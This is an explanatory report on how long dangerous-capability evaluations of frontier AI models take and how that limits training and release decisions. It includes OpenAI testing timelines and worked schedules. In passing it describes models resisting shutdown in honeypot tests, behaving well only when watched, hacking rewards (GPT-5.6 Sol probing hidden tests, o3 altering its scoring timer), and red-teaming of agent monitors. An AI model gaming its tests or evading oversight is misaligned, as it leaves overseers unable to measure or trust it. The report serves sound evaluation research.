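# How the time needed for dangerous-capability evaluations limits decisions about AI models

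## What evaluations for extreme risks are and which decisions wait for them

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence model can do things that would enable harm on a very large scale, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their new models, and outside organisations and government institutes often add their own. The companies use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to let staff work with it, whether to release it and what protections it needs. The tests take from days to months, which is often longer than the time available before a planned release.

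### Frontier models and extreme risks

The models in question are general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers cannot fully predict what abilities they will learn during training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a "frontier" model as one that is close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models, and that also differs from other models in scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. More capable models can cause harm in more ways. Researchers also understand novel models less well, so a developer cannot simply reuse the results from last year's model.

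*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, calls a risk extreme if it could cost tens of thousands of lives, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupt the social and political order on a similar scale, for example by starting a war between states. Developers use slightly different thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Other tests cover biased answers and ordinary mistakes, which fall outside these definitions.

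### Two kinds of evaluation

Extreme harm requires both an ability and a person or system that uses it harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues therefore separated two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to use its abilities in harmful or unintended ways.

OpenAI's biological tests are an example of the first kind. Specialists wrote questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, including troubleshooting the laboratory work, and testers measure how useful the model's answers would be to someone trying to create one. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses and use the best available tooling. This is called elicitation, and OpenAI still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's ability.

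An alignment evaluation might test whether a model resists being shut down. A tester can ask the model, and it may answer that it has no objection, but Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that this proves little about how it would behave with a convincing opportunity to avoid shutdown. A better test is a "honeypot", a staged situation in which misbehaviour looks both possible and useful. The tester might give the model an ordinary task on a computer where it could also disable the program that is about to switch it off, and then watch what it does. Each honeypot covers only one setting, and testers need assurance across many settings.

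Both kinds of test are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model completes a dangerous task or sabotages its own off-switch, the testers have clear evidence, possibly on the first day. If nothing bad happens, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have looked hard enough. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave well only during the test. The reliability of a reassuring result therefore depends largely on how thoroughly the testers searched, and a thorough search takes time.

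Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

### The blueprint of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues also planned when in a model's life to run the tests and what should follow from them. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a plain-language summary, describes the plan in four phases.

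Before a large training run, the developer studies weaker models, either earlier ones or small experimental ones, and tries to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. During the run, researchers repeat the extreme-risk tests at regular intervals. Testing only at the end could miss some capabilities, because a model that has gone through safety training may show little of what the underlying model can do. After training, the developer, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model before release. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, designs new tests based on what it finds, and tests significant updates before launching them.

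The results feed four areas of decision:

- training: a sufficiently worrying result should lead the developer to delay a planned run or pause a current one, find the cause, and then change the training method or build a smaller model;
- deployment: the developer decides whether to release the model at all, and with what restrictions;
- security: a dangerous model needs isolation, monitoring and protection against theft;
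- disclosure: the developer reports results and risk assessments to regulators, other developers and the scientific community.

The paper discusses timing only briefly. "The predeployment evaluation process takes time," Shevlane and colleagues wrote, adding that industry standards or regulation could require a minimum duration, including a minimum for the access of outside researchers and auditors. They did not specify a number of days, but rule-makers have since set some. A footnote advises developers not to plan their research as if every training run will finish on schedule, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors that a certain model will appear on a certain date. This advice is sensible, but a company whose competitors are a few months behind will find it hard to follow.

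### Who does the testing

The developer is the first to test a model. Its staff know how they built the model and have access to parts of it that outsiders do not, which is why Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal evaluation. The obvious weakness of internal evaluation is that the developer also wants to release the model.

External evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research provide some independence. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they have mostly worked remotely. The developer gives them access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, and they send it tasks. METR has also begun to work inside the companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found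 several previously unknown weaknesses.

How much external evaluators can find depends on how long they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. With three weeks or less, they argue, evaluators can usually find the obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also note that longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the tested version no longer closely resembles the released one. This last objection is serious because it means that starting earlier only partly solves the shortage of time.

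Government institutes are the remaining group. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards for testing. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the agreements of May 2026 gave CAISI arrangements with five developers in total: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Such access can lapse. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had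 now declined twice within a month to submit a model.

### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards or stop. Without one, a test score doesn't determine what the developer should do.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release and proper security during development.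 A Critical model also needs safeguards against misuse during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the 2025 framework commits the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, its staff have chosen beforehand a score that counts as a warning sign. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. If the committee decides that the model has crossed the threshold, a second report has to show that the safeguards are sufficient, and the committee may send it back for more evidence. The company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Much of this process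 can start only when the test results are in. OpenAI reduces the delay by starting work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross the threshold, before any formal finding.

The Critical level had existed for some years before OpenAI first assigned it to a model, Astra, in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026. Its staff had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching these thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

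Thresholds of this sort bind only the company that adopts them, and a company that stops at its own threshold loses time. For this reason, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common standards in November 2026. Every developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds.

### Four decisions that can wait for a result

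The earliest decision is whether to continue training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That November Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, the initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would grow if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

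The next decision is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues gave it one sentence, on coding assistants that might insert subtle flaws into software. By 2026 developers were using their most capable models to automate parts of their own research, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues ranked the risks of internal use as a high priority. OpenAI now holds one safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic has begun to wait 14 days before it lets a new model help improve future ones, a voluntary and shorter version of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

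When most people talk about safety testing, they are thinking of the decision about release. A developer can release a model gradually, starting with a few users and adding more as evidence accumulates, or release it with certain functions withheld. Shevlane and colleagues favoured this gradual approach but cautioned that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose extreme risks even in a restricted release.

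The last decision, whether to keep a model released, is never quite final, because users discover new ways of prompting the model and connect it to new tools, and the developer updates it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to reassess a released model continually and be ready to restrict or withdraw it at any time.

### The testing window and the remediation window

Two intervals determine whether a result can still influence a decision. The testing window runs from the day an evaluator first gets access to a representative checkpoint until the day the results are due. A checkpoint is representative if it is close enough to the final model for the results to carry over. The remediation window runs from the day a usable result arrives until the planned use or release. During this window, people have to deliberate, fix the problems the test found and test again.

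An invented schedule shows how the two fit together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | An external evaluator gets access to a representative checkpoint |
| June 10 | Staff begin to use the model inside the company |
| June 15 | The evaluator delivers its results |
| June 30 | Planned public release |

The testing window is 14 days, followed by 15 days for remediation before release. Because the start of testing and the release date are fixed, if the evaluator asks for another week, only eight days remain for remediation. Internal use has no remediation window. The results arrive five days after staff have started working with the model, which is too late for the decision on internal use but still in time for the decision on release.

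Suppose the evaluator reports on June 15 that users can easily get around the model's refusals and obtain help with a biological weapon. The developer has to judge how serious the problem is, choose and build a fix, and then test the fixed model, because the evaluator's results describe the old one. If this takes 20 days, the work ends on July 5, five days after the planned release.

When an evaluation, or fixing the problems it finds, takes longer than the schedule allows, the developer can delay the release, release the model to fewer people, or release it on time with a known weakness. If the evaluation itself is late, the developer can also assume the worst about the model and apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for the results. Each option has disadvantages, and they fall on different people. This report examines which options developers choose and on what evidence.

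## Where the time goes, with a worked schedule

METR's standard test of how well a model works on its own consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People have to prepare the model, restart runs that break and check the results.

The test estimates a model's 50% time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each of its software tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and the horizon is the time at which the chance is 50%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to do a task that takes an expert two hours.

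### Access and setup

The testers first connect to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, METR sets up access controls and debugs new behaviour in the API, the interface its software uses to send requests to the model. The developer also has to prepare the versions and documents the testers need. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026), OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (its written step-by-step reasoning), a guide to setting up its coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

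Preparation shortens this stage, whereas more computing power hardly helps. Charnock and colleagues suggest that both sides follow common standards to spend less time negotiating terms, and that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

### Elicitation

METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, separate from the test tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results, and fix failures caused by the setup rather than by the model's limits. For example, if a model keeps abandoning a programming task because the scaffold cuts off long error messages, a tester has to notice this in the transcript, change the scaffold and try again.

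METR's *Autonomy evals guide*, a working draft from 2024, notes that evaluators underestimate a model if they overlook a fixable failure and overestimate it if they wrongly excuse a genuine one. METR's staff hoped that a small, experienced team could reach a reasonable level of elicitation within a month. A month is longer than the minimum METR now gives for an entire evaluation, although METR has had two more years to improve its tools.

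Money pays for more testers, and computing power lets them try several scaffolds at once. But testers still have to understand a failure before they can fix it, and the fix may expose another failure.

### Running the tests

METR has the agent attempt each task six times independently. Each attempt continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. More computing power helps most at this stage because attempts can run at the same time. METR has to restart some runs because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing.

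A rate limit, a cap on how many requests a tester may send per minute, can slow this stage down much more. Suppose 1,000 runs need 200 requests each. If the developer allows 100 requests a minute, the tester can send all 200,000 in about 33 hours. At 10 requests a minute, sending them would take almost 14 days. The developer can remove this delay by raising the limit.

Testers also need enough runs to trust the result. If a model completes a dangerous task in 3 of 10 runs, its measured success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval (using the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples) is about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval is roughly 22% to 40%, a little over a third as wide.

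Rare failures take far more runs to rule out than common ones. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is 0.99 to the power of *n*. With 10 runs, this is about 90%, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a failure this rare. The chance falls below 5% only at 299 runs. Even 300 clean runs are evidence only about the situations the testers tried, and only if the runs are independent.

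For some tests, deeper access reduces the number of runs needed. If the developer reveals log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, a tester can calculate the chance of a short answer instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. Charnock and colleagues suggest this as a partial substitute when a developer cannot offer more time. It helps less with tasks in which an agent works for hours.

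### Analysis

When the runs finish, METR's staff check whether the model had enough tokens to complete the tasks. They also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff search by hand as well. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this stage particularly difficult. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. More computing power doesn't settle how to count them, because counting a cheating run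 as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown, while counting it as a failure may miss that the model could also have solved the task honestly.

Some tasks have no automatic score. For METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers reviewed the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result is also a reason to doubt that AI can soon take over the slowest parts of testing. Models already help METR find cheating, but on this evidence people still have to design the tests.

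### Deliberation, repair and retest

The developer's decision-makers then have to judge whether the result is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. They can reserve time for this and agree in advance which score requires which action. A deadline may still distort their judgement. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how people under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

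If the problem is real, engineers may retrain the model to refuse certain requests, train a classifier to block them, or restrict access. More computing power speeds up the training, but someone still has to collect examples of the harmful requests and check that the new safeguard doesn't block legitimate users. The time a fix takes varies widely, and Anthropic finished one for Claude Fable 5 only after releasing the model.

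The repaired model then needs another test, with a different purpose from the first. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test a model before and after adding safeguards. The earlier test shows what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model, and the later one shows whether the safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them.

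Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on four older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have put the two models in the same category. The demonstration was rough because the researchers lacked access to versions without safeguards and chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers.

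Testing twice takes more time, but the developer can run the first test while engineers are still building the safeguards. The second test has to wait until the safeguards exist, which is usually close to the release. If the safeguard is a separate classifier, the first test's result on the model's abilities still holds. But if the engineers retrained the model, its abilities may have changed, and the testers may have to repeat part of the first test.

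### A schedule of 15 business days

The time left for repair follows from a subtraction:

**Remediation window = time to release − (setup + elicitation + running + analysis)**

Suppose an evaluator gets access 15 business days before a planned release. The durations below are invented, but a testing period of 13 business days is not unusual.

| Stage | Business days | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| Access and setup | 2 | 2 |
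| Elicitation | 5 | 7 |
| Running the tests | 2 | 9 |
| Analysis | 4 | 13 |
| Deliberation | 2 | 15 (planned release) |
| Safeguard work | 5 | 20 |
| Retest | 3 | 23 |

The first four stages take 13 days, so the remediation window is 15 − 13 = 2 days. Deliberation, safeguard work and the retest need 10. If the evaluator finds a serious problem, the developer has these choices:

- postpone the release by eight business days;
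- release on day 15 to a small group of users, or without the dangerous function, and widen access after the retest;
- install a crude safeguard within the two days, such as a filter that blocks every question on the subject, and accept that it will also block legitimate researchers and that nobody has tested it properly;
- release on day 15 with the known weakness and repair it while people use the model.

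Buying more computing power changes little. If it halves the running time, the developer gains one day and is still seven days short. Skipping elicitation gains five days, which is still not enough, and makes the result much less reliable. To keep the release date and leave ten days for repair, the developer would have to fit all four testing stages into five days.

Changing the checkpoint can use up the time left in the window. If the developer replaces the model on the evening of day 9, the evaluator has to repeat the two days of evaluation runs before starting the four days of analysis. The results then arrive at the end of day 15, provided the elicitation work on the old checkpoint carries over to the new one.

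An evaluator can report clearly dangerous behavior early, but not a reassuring result. If the model shows such behavior during elicitation, the evaluator can report it on day 7, and the repair can finish on day 17, two days late instead of eight.

### Why longer tasks take longer to test

Testers learn most from tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. As models improve, these tasks get longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR that month estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little basis for an upper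 limit. More runs on the same tasks would hardly have narrowed the interval, so METR needed harder tasks. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that take people far longer. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the trend continues, in about six months models will be able to finish tasks that take a person 128 hours.

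Preparing a long task takes weeks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks so that it can measure how long the work takes. Someone who works 40 hours a week needs more than three weeks for one attempt at a 128-hour task, and three attempts take 384 hours of paid work. Testers can prepare tasks before the model arrives if they guess correctly how capable it will be. METR sometimes uses an expert's estimate of the time instead, which is quicker but less reliable.

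Then the model has to attempt the task, probably more than once. Suppose the testers run five rounds of elicitation. In each round the model works on the task to the end, and the testers use what they learn to improve the scaffold for the next. If the model runs day and night, the running time alone is as follows.

| Speed of the model | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 128 hours | 640 hours, or 26.7 days |
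| Five times human speed | 25.6 hours | 128 hours, or 5.3 days |

The second row is probably more realistic. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It doesn't publish exact figures because the speed depends heavily on the setup and the company that runs the model.

Parallel runs do not change these totals. The testers can run 100 copies of the model in each round to estimate its success rate much more accurately, but they still cannot start the second round until they have seen the results of the first. If they need one working day between rounds to read the transcripts and change the scaffold, the four gaps raise the total at five times human speed from 5.3 to 9.3 days. A model 50 times as fast as a person would need only about 13 hours of running time, but the testers would still need the four days between rounds.

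Testers can save some of this time by trying five scaffolds at once in the first round. This works for improvements they have already thought of, but not for an unforeseen failure that first appears after 90 hours of work. They could also save the state of the task shortly before the failure and restart from there, but then they wouldn't learn whether the changed setup would have got that far. They often can't split the task into shorter pieces, because METR deliberately chooses tasks that people cannot easily divide. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

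### What evaluators can do with more days

Charnock and colleagues compared what external evaluators can achieve in shorter and longer periods, assuming the same number of staff. In one to three weeks, evaluators find the obvious problems with basic prompting, known attacks and public benchmarks, which also give a rough estimate of the model's abilities. They usually have no time to build a scaffold for the particular model, so elicitation may be shallow.

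With 20 business days or more, evaluators can design tests for the specific model, debug them and repeat them often enough for reliable statistics. They are then more likely to find hidden abilities, and they can correct false alarms that might otherwise lead a developer to delay a harmless model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given external evaluators more time than that.

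These conclusions come from published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody gave two equally good teams the same model for different lengths of time and compared what they found. It is plausible that more time produces better evaluations, but the evidence does not show that day 20 is a threshold.

In the schedule above, 20 days of testing would end five days after the release. To allow for testing and ten days of repair, the evaluator would need access 30 business days, or six weeks, before the planned date. More information from the developer would not necessarily shorten this period. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with little time may be unable to use additional documents, and that deeper access usually takes longer to use.

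Some questions take even longer to answer. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The evidence included benchmark scores, interviews and informal polls of employees. Anthropic completed training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026, so it can train a model's successor before a study of this length ends.

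### Detection lag

Testers may also discover a dangerous ability only several models after it first appeared. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of this detection lag, in which each AI system has a true level of danger on a single scale. Nobody can observe that level directly, so it is estimated as the highest level at which tests detect a dangerous ability. The estimate's accuracy depends on how sensitive the tests are at each level.

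If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, and the system has passed the threshold by a distance *d*, the chance that the tests have still not detected the crossing is

**P(missed) = exp(−k × d)**

In Bova and colleagues' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and their results correspond to *k* values of 2 and 0.5. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 time steps on average, and the less sensitive ones after 1.5. When AI reaches the top of the scale, there is still an 8% chance that the less sensitive tests have missed the crossing, since exp(−0.5 × 5) is about 0.08.

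They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to design tests for the most dangerous abilities, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The less sensitive tests now have a exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 40%, chance of missing the crossing. The more sensitive tests miss it about 10% of the time, because they usually catch it before the system reaches level 6. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

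A time step in the model is a unit of AI progress, not a number of days, and the model does not represent how long an evaluation takes, so its connection with short testing windows is indirect. Bova and colleagues expect competition to keep testing time short and reduce investment in new tests, which lowers sensitivity for the newest and most capable models. They chose their numbers for illustration, assumed there were no false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable, and found it hard to derive real sensitivities from the published evaluations of METR and Apollo Research. The 40% figure is therefore not an estimate for any actual test.

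METR's tests in the spring of 2026 nevertheless resembled the second example. They had many tasks of up to eight hours but few longer ones, and the newest models had reached the range where the measurements were unreliable.

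## OpenAI's testing periods from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI now gave its safety testers days instead of months. Eight people familiar with the tests had spoken to the newspaper, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but some had less than a week to test o3, which was about to come out. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

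TechBriefly (2025), relaying the same investigation, reported that testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. A one-week test would have missed them. But this recollection is anonymous and lacks details of the capabilities. GPT-4's testers also probably spent part of those two months working out what to look for, whereas people testing a later model can start from what they learned on earlier ones.

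### The published dates

OpenAI and its external evaluators have published enough testing dates to check part of this account, and Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them. Chen drafted the timeline with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, made corrections after spot checks, and advises readers to consult the originals. His entries for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.5 match documents from OpenAI and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. The other testing dates below come from his quotations and summaries of OpenAI's system cards and METR's reports.

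| Model and tester | First access | End of testing | Release | Days left before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began in August 2022 | Not stated | March 2023 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, outside red teamers | Early March 2024 | Late June 2024 | May 13, 2024 | None; testing continued for about six weeks after release |
| o1-mini, METR | August 28, 2024 | September 9, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 3 |
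| o1-preview, METR | September 3, 2024 | September 9, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 3 |
| GPT-4.5, METR | Not stated; 7 days of access | Not stated | February 27, 2025 | Unknown |
| o3 and o4-mini, METR | Not stated; 15 days or three weeks of work | Not stated | April 16, 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-5, METR | July 10, 2025 | August 1, 2025 (preliminary results) | August 7, 2025 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | November 4, 2025 | November 14, 2025 (preliminary results) | November 19, 2025 | 5 |
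| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | April 2, 2026 | April 9, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 14 |

These dates cover only some of the testing. OpenAI also runs its own evaluations, and several outside groups may test the same model for different lengths of time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists five external evaluators, including SecureBio. Chen warns that evaluators tested many models without disclosing how long they had, so the published periods may not be typical.

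The time evaluators have access to a model can differ from the time they spend testing it. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but its evaluation took three weeks. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR shared preliminary findings after ten days and described the whole evaluation as taking two weeks, so it presumably kept working after the first results. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, counting the first and last. In that time, three experts spent about 22 hours in total manually questioning the model, in addition to the automated tests.

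The distinction between working days and calendar days may also explain the conflicting figures for o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both figures may describe the same period. Neither organisation has confirmed this, and if OpenAI meant calendar days, the two accounts differ by almost a week.

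### From GPT-4o to o3

GPT-4o seems to have had a generous testing period. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of testing by more than 100 red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. Ten started on early checkpoints in March 2024, and 65 were taking part by the last two phases. About ten weeks of this testing took place before the launch.

However, much of the work concerned the model's new voice functions and ordinary harms, such as erotic content, copyright violations and imitation of a user's voice, so it isn't evidence that anyone had ten weeks to test for extreme risks. Windows Central cited a 2024 report that OpenAI had left its own safety team little time before the launch. A source in that report complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The model could have had a long period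 of general red teaming and still had a rushed test of dangerous capabilities.

The o1 models came out in September of that year. METR had o1-mini for 12 days and o1-preview for six, and found that neither outperformed the best public model it had tested. But METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities, because small changes to the scaffold were still raising performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. OpenAI therefore had only a lower bound on what the models could do when it received the result three days before release.

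METR had seven days to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had longer with o3 but still described the time as relatively short and noted that it had used only simple scaffolds. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

The o3 evaluation still found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of all task attempts. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task that involved making a calculation run faster, it successfully tampered with the code that scored its work, for example by changing the timer. METR could report this confidently after two or three weeks, but it could not be as confident that o3 had no further abilities. This fits the pattern Charnock and colleagues describe for evaluations of this length.

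### Whether the periods kept getting shorter

METR had 22 days from its first access to GPT-5 until its preliminary results, more than three times as long as it had with o1-preview. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*).

Part of the improvement came from information rather than time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a set of questions whose answers from OpenAI made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. This helped it judge that the model was probably not hiding its abilities, which is hard to tell from scores alone.

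The next testing periods were even shorter. METR shared its preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after ten days, and SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* doesn't list a METR evaluation of GPT-5.5, so METR's series of OpenAI models has a gap between November 2025 and June 2026.

If the six-month figure for GPT-4 is right, testing periods fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. Since then, the documented periods have varied between one and about three weeks, without a steady decline. The early drop is hard to measure because the GPT-4 figure covers testing in general, while most of the later ones cover a single organisation's evaluation. The GPT-5.5 entry describes a biology test and the ones before it describe tests of autonomy, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of OpenAI's policy. The o3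 figures are compatible with the Financial Times report, since METR may have had two or three weeks while other testers had only days.

Most of these schedules left little time to fix problems. OpenAI had three working days after METR's tests of the o1 models, four after the preliminary results on GPT-5 and three after those on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The hypothetical schedule in the previous section needed ten working days for deliberation, safeguard work and a retest. Only GPT-5.5's schedule left that much time, and only if SecureBio delivered its results on the day its access ended.

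In the other cases, serious findings would probably have forced OpenAI to either delay the release or rush a fix. The published conclusions did not require either. METR, for example, did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk.

### What automation can and cannot shorten

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated testing had made the company more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

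Automation speeds up running the tests. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 answer all 322 questions in its virology test at least ten times, and software can collect those more than 3,000 answers quickly. Software can also do some of the analysis, as in METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning.

But another of SecureBio's tests shows why people still have to read the transcripts. In nine tasks, the model had to plan and carry out steps in designing proteins, using specialised biological software. GPT-5.5 often said it would not help and then helped anyway. In one task, it refused at some point in every run, but in many runs it went on to research an "alternative" plan that met many of the original requirements. A program that counts refusals would classify the model as safe, and one that scores answers would give it partial credit without recording that it had refused.

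The refusals also left SecureBio with few usable runs on most of these tasks, so it could draw only limited conclusions about the model's ability. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. SecureBio did not attribute these limits to the short testing period, but rewriting prompts and searching for ways around refusals take people additional days.

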